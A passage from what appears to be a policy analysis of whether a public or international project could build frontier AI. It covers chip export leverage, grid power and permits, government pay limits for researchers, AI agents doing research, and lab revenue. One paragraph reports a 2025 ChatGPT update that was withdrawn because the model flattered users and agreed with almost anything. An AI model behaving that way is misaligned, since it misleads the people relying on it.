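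How quickly an export cutoff would hurt depends on the product. If South Korea withheld memory, Nvidia would have trouble shipping processors within months. If the Netherlands withheld new lithography machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it has, and the cutoff would hurt the factories it is building for 2028 and after. Both governments would be asking their most valuable companies to give up their best customers. The United States could retaliate with its own cutoffs, since ASML gets its light sources from a subsidiary in San Diego and Korean chip factories use American equipment.

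Threats of this kind can also speed up the search for other suppliers. In 2019 Japan tightened exports to South Korea of three chemicals used in chips and displays. Korean factories kept running, and the South Korean government spent heavily on replacing Japanese suppliers. A middle-power project would probably do better with a modest request, such as a guaranteed few per cent of Nvidia's output at the normal price. Forethought similarly argues that when allies seek membership of a US-led project, the less they ask for, the less credible their threats need to be.

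### Who would object

Other governments would object if chips meant for their companies went to the project. In April 2020 the Trump administration used the Defense Production Act to get more masks from 3M and asked it to stop exporting American-made ones to Canada and Latin America. 3M warned that other countries would retaliate. It kept exporting, and agreed to import more than 160 million masks, mostly from its factory in China. If a US-led project diverted Nvidia's chips from Europe, there would be a similar risk that the Netherlands would retaliate by restricting exports of ASML's chipmaking machines, unless it was a member.

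Labs that lost their place in the queue would probably sue. They would have trouble winning damages from Nvidia, because the Act protects suppliers who break other contracts to fill a rated order. But they could still challenge the government's claim that a general-purpose AI project counts as national defence. If a court suspended the order for a few months, it could seriously harm a project with a lead of only a few months.

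The AI boom is already hurting other chip users. Makers of older types of chip and the companies that package them have been raising prices, and some chip designers have orders but no supply, according to Chen's *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (2026). Wei told investors in July that rising component prices were hurting sales of consumer goods. If a public project took half of the new AI chips and the labs outbid everyone else for the rest, these shortages would get worse.

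US priority orders for COVID-19 vaccines caused shortages in unexpected places. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics ran short of Tepezza, a drug for an eye disease linked to the thyroid, because the contractor that filled its vials had to make room for vaccines. Patients waited months for the drug. The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, complained that the American rules were holding up its supplies of bags and filters. The US government removed the priority ratings from three vaccines in June 2021, when its own vaccine shortage had eased. A public AI project could not give up its priority so soon, because private labs would go back to buying as many chips as they could.

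## Could governments give it electricity, land and permits that companies cannot get?

Governments could probably approve a large data centre and connect it to the grid faster than a company could on its own. But they already offer companies public land, quick permits and extra power, so a joint project would gain little advantage unless they stopped doing so. It would also face obstacles that a company doesn't, such as public procurement rules and arguments over which country hosts the site.

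### What holds up a large data centre

Connecting a data centre to the grid usually takes longer than constructing the building. Before connecting it, the network company has to check that its lines and substations can carry the load, and it often has to build new ones. AI sites are especially difficult to supply because their servers' power use can swing by more than half of capacity within a second, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an April 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of power stations, storage and large users are stuck in connection queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. In 2025 the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of the data centre capacity planned by 2030.

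Some American developers avoid the queue by generating power on site with gas turbines. Their proposed projects total 47 gigawatts, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), but only about a fifth of them had started clearing land or building by April. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, so new buyers face a long wait. A site without a grid connection also needs 30–70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand.

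*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the April report, gives the equipment waiting times below. The other figures come from Epoch AI. Many of these steps can run at the same time.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| High-end memory | 1–2 years |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Building a large US power station | 2–6 years |
| US federal environmental review, 2010–2018 | 4.5 years on average |
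| Gas turbines | 5 years |

Federal environmental review applies only when a federal agency owns the land, pays for the project or has to permit it. Most American data centres stand on private land and avoid federal review, though they still need state permits for air pollution and water. In 2023, Congress set a two-year limit on the longest reviews.

In its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, the IEA expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2025. Their carbon emissions would rise by 70% (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*), which would be awkward for a European project whose members have legal climate targets. The IEA counted 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, about equal to the United Kingdom's peak demand (Morales, 2026, *AI data center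 power demand will double by 2030*). In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than all customers there now use at peak times (Jiemian News, 2026). Many of them will never be built, but they still take up places in the queue for grid connections.

### Local votes against data centres

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction. The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Voters were angry about electricity bills and pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), and were also concerned about land use and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*).

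State politics is also shifting against data centres. Texas, where OpenAI has its largest site, elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Its new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a state tax break for data centres that is projected to cost almost $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

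If more places refuse private data centres, a government that can override those refusals might give a public project sites that no company could get. But it would have to overrule the voters who had just rejected such sites, and higher electricity bills would be just as unpopular if a public project caused them.

### What a state can do

Forethought suggests governments could help an international project by commissioning power stations, waiving environmental rules, redirecting electricity and easing zoning. Governments have used most of these powers since the start of 2025, usually to help private companies or the whole grid.

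**A government can offer its own land.** In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres (Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina). It invited companies to build there and aimed to have data centres running by the end of 2027. In October the Air Force offered to lease more than 3,000 acres on five bases. Some of this land has unusually good power lines, such as the old uranium plant at Paducah, which could draw about 3 gigawatts. But building on federal land triggers a federal environmental review that private sites usually avoid.

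Governments can override a local refusal, but the permission may not survive a legal challenge. In July 2025 British ministers approved a 90-megawatt data centre at Iver, west of London, that the local council had refused. Campaigners took the ministers to court. In January 2026 the ministers conceded a legal error in their handling of the environmental assessment and agreed that the court should quash the permission, which left the developer without a secure permit six months after the approval.

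**Governments can shorten or skip environmental reviews.** In May 2025, the US Department of the Interior used emergency procedures to review a uranium mine in Utah in 11 days, though the mine still needed state permits. In October 2024, Congress exempted many subsidised chip factories from federal environmental review altogether.

**Governments could change the order of the connection queue.** PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern US states, got federal approval in February 2025 to let some power stations jump its queue. In May it chose 51 projects totalling 11.8 gigawatts, many of them upgrades to existing plants. Developers who had been waiting for years objected. Regulators could approve similar priority for a public data centre, but it would still need a source of power.

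**Redirecting existing supply.** In May 2025, a week before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to stay open, and then kept renewing the order. By the end of September this had cost $80 million after electricity sales, and customers across much of the Midwest have to cover that cost. The order kept power on the grid for everyone, whereas taking power from other customers for one AI project would be much harder to defend. In emergencies, governments tend to do the opposite. During a winter storm in January 2026, the department allowed grid operators to call on data centres' backup generators to help keep homes supplied.

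A government can pay for a power station that no company would risk building, but it can't finish one in time for a race measured in months. In July 2025 the British government gave final approval to Sizewell C, a nuclear plant in which it is the largest shareholder. The plant will cost about £38 billion and produce 3.2 gigawatts, but not until the late 2030s.

France could supply electricity to a middle-power project sooner. In 2024 it exported 89 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported, an average of about 10 gigawatts. Using that power at home would leave less for neighbours such as Germany, Italy and Switzerland, all of which would be founders or early partners in the European plan. The project would also need transmission lines with enough capacity to its site.

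### Would a national project have enough power?

Berg and Ho estimated that the 27 million H100-equivalents in their hypothetical US national project would need about 7.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's average of 5.7. They thought the government could supply this much power by the end of 2027, even if every chip had to be in one place. Companies were already planning to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants that year, much of it for data centres. The government could concentrate these plants around the project and use the Defense Production Act to have its equipment orders filled first. They estimated the cost at about $8 billion.

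Their other option was to expand a private site already under construction, at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania, and requisition power from nearby plants. The extra power would be about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. Berg and Ho expected other plants to fill the gap, so residents would barely notice.

The 7.4 gigawatt estimate looks too low. If OpenAI now needs 5 to 6 gigawatts for about 7 million H100-equivalents, 27 million would need 19 to 23 gigawatts. More efficient chips would reduce this, but Berg and Ho had already allowed for a 40% improvement each year. Much of the difference probably comes from their assumption that the chips run at 40% utilisation, which they used to discount the power estimate. A chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic still draws much more than 40% of its maximum power. Without the discount, their estimate would be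 18.5 gigawatts.

Gas would also be harder to arrange than expected. If the site ran entirely on its own turbines, the IEA's 30–70% margin would raise even the 7.4-gigawatt figure to between 9.6 and 12.6 gigawatts. That is more than the combined capacity of all the new gas plants planned for 2027. A government that ordered turbines now would normally receive them in 2031.

Priority orders could shorten that wait. GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines. All three countries would be founders of the US-led project that Forethought describes. A middle-power project that included Germany would have one of these manufacturers in a member country, so it would have more influence over its supply of turbines than of AI chips. Under either project, electricity companies elsewhere would have to wait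 longer for turbines.

If the US project took over private companies' data centres along with their chips, as Berg and Ho assumed, most of the power would come with them. Electricity is a bigger problem for a project that has to build its own data centres alongside those of the labs.

### Companies already get much of this help

The day before the Energy Department named its four sites, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and make federal land available for them. The order covers projects that add more than 100 megawatts of demand or involve at least $500 million of investment, so practically any site a frontier lab would want qualifies. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft will buy the power.

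European governments do much the same. The United Kingdom's first "AI Growth Zone", an area with easier planning and better access to power, is at Culham, home of its national fusion laboratory. In February 2025, EDF, France's state-owned electricity company, offered data centre developers four of its own sites with 2 gigawatts of grid connections.

Technology companies, like states, can pay for new electricity supplies. They signed about 40% of all corporate power purchase agreements in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Contracts for small nuclear reactors now cover 45 gigawatts, though hardly any of these reactors exist yet.

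A government could reserve its best sites for the joint project, but labs could still use private land or go to friendlier states or abroad. To deny them electricity as well, it would have to stop utilities from connecting them, which would restrict the labs rather than benefit the project.

The IEA recommends faster grid connections for data centres that agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. This would give an advantage to a public project that did little inference, even without special treatment from government, because training can pause for a few hours. Private labs can make the same offer for their training sites, but less easily for the sites that serve paying customers, who expect answers at once.

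### How fast public projects build

xAI finished the first stage of Colossus in four months by putting the chips in an empty factory in Memphis and running gas turbines, up to 35 by campaigners' count, before it had air pollution permits. The county later gave it a permit for 15. A public body would struggle to justify doing the same, and the 1–2 years that Epoch AI considers normal is a fairer comparison.

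| Project | Starting point | Time to full opening | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, first stage (xAI) | Start of work on the site | 4 months | 100,000 |
| Isambard-AI (United Kingdom) | Announcement in September 2023 | 22 months | 5,448 |
| JUPITER's main section (EU and Germany) | Contract in October 2023 | 23 months | 24,000 |
| Gigafactories (EU) | Announcement in February 2025 | About 40 months, if on time | 100,000 or more each |

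Public projects can build at a reasonable speed once they have a contract, but they lose more time before that. The Commission took 17 months from announcing the gigafactories to opening the bidding, more than four times as long as xAI needed for the first stage of Colossus. Britain announced a national supercomputer in Edinburgh in October 2023, shelved it in August 2024 after a change of government, and revived it in June 2025.

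Procurement rules add to the delay. Public bodies usually have to advertise large contracts, compare bids by published criteria and defend their choice if a losing bidder sues. The Pentagon opened bidding for JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, in July 2018 and chose Microsoft 15 months later. Amazon sued, a judge halted the work, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021.

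Governments can avoid some of this. An international organisation can write its own procurement rules, and a project that hires an existing lab could leave most of the buying to that lab. The project could also start the permitting process before its funding arrives, which Epoch AI mentions as a way to save time.

### Choosing a host and dividing the contracts

Members of a joint project can argue for a long time over where to build it, as they did with ITER, the experimental fusion reactor. The European Union first had to choose between Cadarache in France and Vandellòs in Spain. It picked Cadarache in November 2003 and gave Spain the headquarters of its ITER agency. A month later the six partners split, with China and Russia backing the French site and the United States and South Korea backing Rokkasho in Japan.

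Japan gave way in June 2005. In return, it got a fifth of the staff posts for about a tenth of the cost, the right to nominate the first director, and some of the contracts that would have gone to European companies. Europe also agreed to help pay for other fusion research facilities in Japan.

Dividing the work among ITER's members caused trouble later. They contribute most of the project as finished parts instead of money, so that each can give contracts to its own companies. Europe makes five of the nine sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel and South Korea makes four. In 2022 the ITER organisation found that the edges of the first sections were too far from the design to weld together as planned, and the repairs added to the project's delays.

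An AI project would buy thousands of identical chips and mostly standard equipment, so it should have fewer of these problems. Its members might still insist on their own suppliers. JUPITER's designers reserved one section for Rhea1, a processor from the French company SiPearl. Rhea1 was years late, and the machine opened in September 2025 without that section.

Forethought proposes agreeing in advance to put half of the project's data centre capacity in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, so that the United States could not take over the data centres once they had produced AGI. Spreading out the sites would give the other members some security, but the project would need permits, grid connections and local consent in up to nine countries.

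## Could it hire the researchers who build frontier models?

Pay would be a small part of a frontier project's costs. Hiring 500 top researchers at $5 million each would cost $2.5 billion a year, about 5% of the $50 billion that OpenAI expects to spend on compute in 2026. But governments rarely pay their scientists even $500,000, so the member governments would have to let the project exceed their pay scales. The project would also be recruiting people who own valuable shares in rival companies and work with AI models that nobody outside those companies can use.

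### What the labs pay

Base salaries for research engineers at the leading American labs started at about $300,000 in 2025, but shares made up most of the pay. OpenAI's share awards that year reportedly averaged $1.5 million across all of its roughly 4,000 employees.

Meta offered far more in the summer of 2025, when it was hiring for a new AI lab, largely from its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, reportedly turned down $125 million over four years and then accepted $250 million. The largest reported offer, up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Meta disputed the figure. Tulloch refused at first but joined Meta that October.

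Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made its employees' older share awards far more valuable. Private investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025. At the end of its first day of trading it was worth about $1.75 trillion, 28 times as much. Suppose a researcher joined in March 2025 and was due $2 million of shares in instalments over four years. If new share issues have since diluted that stake by a third, it was worth about $38 million at the end of that first day, and the researcher had not yet received $22 million of it. A joint project that wanted to hire this researcher might have to replace the $22 million they would lose by leaving.

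The listing could also help a public employer. People who have made millions from their shares may care less about their next salary, and the company's new recruits can't expect another 28-fold rise. US federal employees are generally barred from working on matters that affect a company whose shares they own. Researchers who want to join the government can sell their shares once they trade on a stock exchange, though staff usually have to wait some months after a listing.

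### What governments pay

| Employer | Upper limit on yearly pay | Year |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government, standard pay scale | about $197,000 | 2026 |
| US national laboratories run by contractors | $671,000 reimbursed per person | 2025 |
| EU institutions, top grade | roughly €300,000 | 2025 |
| CERN, top of the staff scale | roughly 240,000 Swiss francs | 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute, technical staff | £145,000 | 2026 |

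EU and CERN staff pay no national income tax on their salaries, so their pay is worth more than it looks. But few scientists reach the top grades. The European plan by Juijn and colleagues budgets an average of €500,000 per employee, far above the pay at the highest EU grade.

AISI's top rate of £145,000 (about $190,000) is an eighth of OpenAI's average share award, but it is generous for British public science. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), the national institute for data science and AI, advertised senior research posts in August for up to £58,482. AISI can't go much higher without paying researchers more than their managers. Jobsgopublic's *Director AISI* advertised AISI's top job at up to £162,500. The official who oversees AISI and about 500 staff was to earn £174,000, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*.

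### Ways round the ceilings

AISI used a special pay authority to offer up to £145,000. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* divides the top package into a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. The US Department of Homeland Security had less success with a similar pay system for cybersecurity experts. Congress authorised the system in 2014, but the department didn't launch it until November 2021. It allowed salaries of up to $255,800, or $332,100 in some expensive areas. The department hoped to hire 150 people in the first year but missed that target.

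Contractors run 16 of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, so most of the staff are not federal employees. A contractor can pay what it likes, but the government reimburses only up to the limit in the table. The law lets agencies make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers, which a joint project could use. Lawrence Livermore, one of these laboratories, kept a fusion team together long enough that in December 2022 it got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had put in. But for most of that time, few private companies were trying to hire those physicists.

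Some public bodies are legally independent and can set their own pay. The Tennessee Valley Authority, an electricity company owned by the US government, paid its last chief executive around $10 million a year. President Trump attacked the salary in 2020 and removed the board's chair, but the pay later went up. Canada's public pension investor, CPP Investments, has paid its chief executive more than C$5 million a year and recruits from banks and private equity firms.

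The Centre for Future Generations wants its European project to be a Joint Undertaking, a type of body under the EU treaties, and expects this to let the project act like a start-up. But existing Joint Undertakings such as EuroHPC employ people on EU staff terms, so the members would have to write an exception on pay into the project's founding law.

When a researcher is seconded, their employer keeps paying their salary, so the project doesn't need a new pay scale. This can lead to unequal pay for the same work, as it did at JET, a European fusion experiment in England. Britain's atomic energy authority employed the British staff and paid them much less than colleagues with European contracts. The British staff sued, and in 2004 a European court ruled that the Commission had acted unlawfully and owed them compensation. An AI project might have lab researchers on $5 million working alongside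 university staff on €80,000.

The simplest way around the pay ceilings is to hire an existing lab as a contractor, as Forethought suggests. The researchers would stay with their employer and keep their shares. A US-led project could do this far more easily than one led by middle powers.

### Who has joined the UK's AI Security Institute

The record of Britain's AISI is the best evidence of who will work for a government at a fraction of lab pay. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower salaries. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* (Reddel and Pataki) recommends that Europe take the same approach and hire a few prominent researchers whom others want to work with. AISI hired Geoffrey Irving and its American counterpart hired Paul Christiano, both formerly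 of OpenAI.

The civil service had to make exceptions to its hiring rules for AISI. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) calls AISI's candidates some of the most heavily recruited people in their fields and describes how the Commission adapted to their expectations. The Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the heads of testing and alignment among the people AISI appointed by exception. The head of testing got a 24-month temporary appointment.

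There is less public evidence about departures. Temporary contracts make some turnover inevitable, and the institute was looking for a director in June 2026. Two-year appointments suit people who want to work in government for a while before going back to a lab, but a joint project would lose them just as they had learned how its systems worked.

The AI Security Institute also tests models rather than building them. In job adverts such as *Misuse Red Team*, it stresses direct access to the prime minister's office and work with frontier developers. People who join for those reasons might refuse to work for a project that was competing with the labs. A project that needs experts in very large training runs would also be recruiting from a different and smaller group.

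### What researchers want besides money

Researchers don't always follow the highest offer. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found in 2025 that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for at least two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the other way round. Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously may explain part of this, but its shares were also rising fast.

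Many researchers want to publish, and labs have become more secretive. Google DeepMind reportedly began delaying some generative AI papers by six months. A public project could offer more freedom to publish, as the European Future AI Initiative plans to, but one trying to build a lead would probably impose similar restrictions.

Compute is the other big attraction. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that the people Meta was recruiting wanted as many chips and as few subordinates as possible. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for research. If 2,000 people shared that half, each would have had about 435. The European Future AI Initiative's yearly allocation equals 11,400 chips running continuously. If those chips were H100s, they would provide 435 each for only about 26 people.

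A better-funded project could do well on compute per researcher. The European plan's 200,000 "superchips" each contain two Blackwell processors, and together they equal roughly 900,000 H100s. Split among 500 researchers, that is 1,800 each, four times OpenAI's figure for 2025. OpenAI's compute has probably quadrupled since then, so the plan would now offer about the same amount. A small team with a lot of compute is probably the best offer a public project could make to researchers who already have money.

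### Clearances, passports and moving house

A project that guarded its models like military secrets would exclude many of the researchers it wanted. US security clearances normally require citizenship. The think tank MacroPolo found that, among the top fifth of AI researchers working in the United States in 2022, 38% had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those who studied abroad have since become citizens, but a strict citizenship rule could still exclude a large part of any existing lab's staff. Top-secret clearances have also recently taken more than six months to process.

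Britain's AISI can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but security clearance is separate. The standard clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who moved from San Francisco might wait two years to see the most sensitive work, and a leading lab's compute could grow ninefold or more in that time.

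A middle-power project would have to persuade many people to move. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that little of the top AI talent works in Europe and that Europe struggles to keep it. Recruiting locally is also difficult. Google DeepMind has reportedly used contracts that stop some London staff from joining a competitor for up to a year, terms that California does not enforce. In late 2024 OpenAI opened a Zurich office with three researchers hired from Google DeepMind, but all three had left for Meta by the following summer.

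### The payroll and the politics

Whether the project can afford $5 million per researcher depends on how much it spends on everything else. The table compares the payroll for 500 researchers with OpenAI's compute bill and with the European plan's entire budget of about $12 billion a year.

| Average yearly pay | Total for 500 people | Share of $50 billion compute bill | Share of European plan's budget |
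|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $0.1 billion | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| $1 million | $0.5 billion | 1% | 4% |
| $5 million | $2.5 billion | 5% | 21% |
| $20 million | $10 billion | 20% | 83% |

For a project on OpenAI's scale, politics would be a bigger obstacle to hiring than money. Even ten people on Deitke's reported terms, about $62.5 million a year each, would add $625 million a year, or a little over 1% of the compute bill. A project with the European plan's budget would have to choose between researchers and chips. In either case, the labs could raise their offers, so part of the payroll would go to higher wages rather than more research.

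Voters accept very high public salaries in some cases. The University of Georgia, a public university, pays its American football coach, Kirby Smart, about $13 million a year, and ticket sales, television rights and donors cover much of the cost. The Tennessee Valley Authority sells electricity, and CPP Investments earns returns on pension money. These employers all have their own income, whereas a project funded by taxes would have to defend paying 500 people more than ten times the US president's $400,000 salary. A project with shareholders, such as MacAskill's Intelsat proposal, could give its researchers equity, which would make them rich only if the project became valuable.

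### Research by AI agents

AI agents now do a growing share of the work that these researchers used to do. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median researcher's use of agents at more than $600 a day at the prices customers pay. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises a second OpenAI report, put the figure at $2,400 by October. At that rate, a researcher's agents would cost $600,000 over 250 working days, three times the top of the standard US federal pay scale.

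| Time a person would need | Success without help, March 2026 | Success without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so better models may explain only part of the improvement. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. In September OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and that agents did very little high-level planning.

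*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments. A model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it on one H100, and the model uses the results to design the next. Each attempt at a task has 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two for each of the eight tasks, and compared the models with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it would need about 17 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the best expert 40. With so few tasks, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. The model cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

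The tasks gave quick, clear feedback, and the researchers had already chosen the problems. Models do worse at deciding what is worth studying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers researchers later published. The agents could identify the directions a field was taking but were much worse at turning them into concrete approaches.

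### Fewer people, or a bigger head start for the labs?

If agents can do most of the research, a joint project could manage with fewer top researchers. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. At that rate, a project that needed 500 researchers might need only 300. Opus 5.5, which is available to outsiders, can already beat experts at part of the job.

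The labs, however, get the best agents first. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. A public project would start without that knowledge or the labs' unreleased models.

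How much a project would lose by using older agents depends on which TasteVal trend matters more. The best models' compute efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, a project whose agents were six months behind would get a quarter as much out of each hour of experiments. Even with three times a lab's compute, it would make less progress than the lab. But the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, so the same delay would lower that quality by about 25%.

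The first trend is more worrying for a project trying to build a lead, because experiments use most of a lab's research compute. Extra chips would not fully make up for weaker agents. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a bigger cluster lets researchers run more experiments at once, but each new round still has to wait for the results of the last.

A joint project might not even be able to use the labs' released models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using their services to build competing models, and in August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms. Governments currently have little power over unreleased models. AISI tests some before release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it relies on the companies' goodwill and can't compel them to share anything. A lab would have much less reason to share models with a government that was trying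 to put it out of business.

A US-led project that hired Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would get the unreleased models along with the staff. A middle-power project would probably have to rely on open-weight models until it had trained its own. That makes its first few hundred researchers more important, because they would have to catch up while using weaker agents than their rivals.

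## What would it lose if it did not sell its models?

A joint project that did not sell its models would lose income that grows as the models improve, and some of what labs learn from their users. It could probably buy most of that knowledge for a few hundred million dollars a year, but the income would be much harder to replace. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, more than the European plan by Juijn and colleagues would spend in a year. In return, the project could use all its chips for research, but that is a one-off gain worth about three to six months.

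### How sales pay for better models

A frontier lab sells access to its models and spends the income on compute. It also shows its sales figures to investors, who provide more money for compute. The lab uses the compute to develop a better model, which attracts new customers and does more work for existing ones. This raises sales, so the lab can buy more compute. This loop is one reason *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) follows the labs' revenue closely.

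Anthropic's annualised revenue (usually a recent month's revenue times twelve) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. It reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough to set off this growth around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Much of the money came from existing customers, who were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

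Compute costs grew more slowly than sales until the summer, when Anthropic had to rent extra capacity at short notice. The table combines figures from *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Parekh, Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

| Anthropic | First quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
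|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $0.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $0.9 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Compute cost per dollar of revenue | $2.51 | $0.48 | $0.58 |

Anthropic has used little of its investors' money. By the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, Parekh reports. Its revenue since the start of 2023 was about $21 billion, so customers had paid for roughly two thirds of its spending. Its next stage of spending depends more on investors and lenders. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

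The loop can also stall, as it has at OpenAI. In *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, Dina (2026) reports that the company's revenue rose by almost 50% in the third quarter to $10 billion, helped by new models and steep price cuts, though it still made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. But at the end of November annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. In *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, Forlini (2026) attributes this partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and reports that OpenAI is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Still, OpenAI reportedly has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at this year's expected cash burn of $45 billion, so one weak model doesn't drive a lab this large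 out of frontier training.

A joint project would depend on a budget instead of sales revenue, and legislators who vote on that budget each year might not raise it just because a model did well. The European plan's $12 billion a year is about 30% of what Anthropic now spends on compute, and would be less than 8% if Anthropic's spending quadrupled again over the next year.

### What labs learn from their users

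Labs also learn from the people who use their models. When a model fails, users complain, rephrase the question or give up, and the lab can turn these failures into tests and training examples. It can see from its logs which tasks people bring most often. The lab uses this information to train the next model, which attracts more use.

In early experiments, users' questions mattered more than their ratings. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts. Customers supplied about four fifths of the roughly 33,000 prompts used to train the scoring system. People preferred the resulting model to the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger.

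Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested the value of such data by training versions of a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. Increasing the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on questions typical of the site from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did not improve its score on a general knowledge test. User data therefore seems to make a model better at what those users ask for, which is very valuable to a company that sells to them but less so to a project that wants general research ability.

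Products with very frequent feedback benefit more. The coding tool Cursor, which suggests the next edit as a programmer types, handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025. Its developer retrained the model on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. A joint project without a popular product could not easily collect data like this.

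User ratings can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it because the model had started flattering users and agreeing with almost anything. The company said a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

The most valuable customers may not provide much training data. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, and Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses. In August 2025 Anthropic started asking consumers to let it train on their chats. Anthropic can still study usage in aggregate. In 2024 its researchers sorted a million conversations by topic without reading them individually, and found that the largest category, web and mobile app development, made up more than a tenth of them.

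### Substitutes for user feedback

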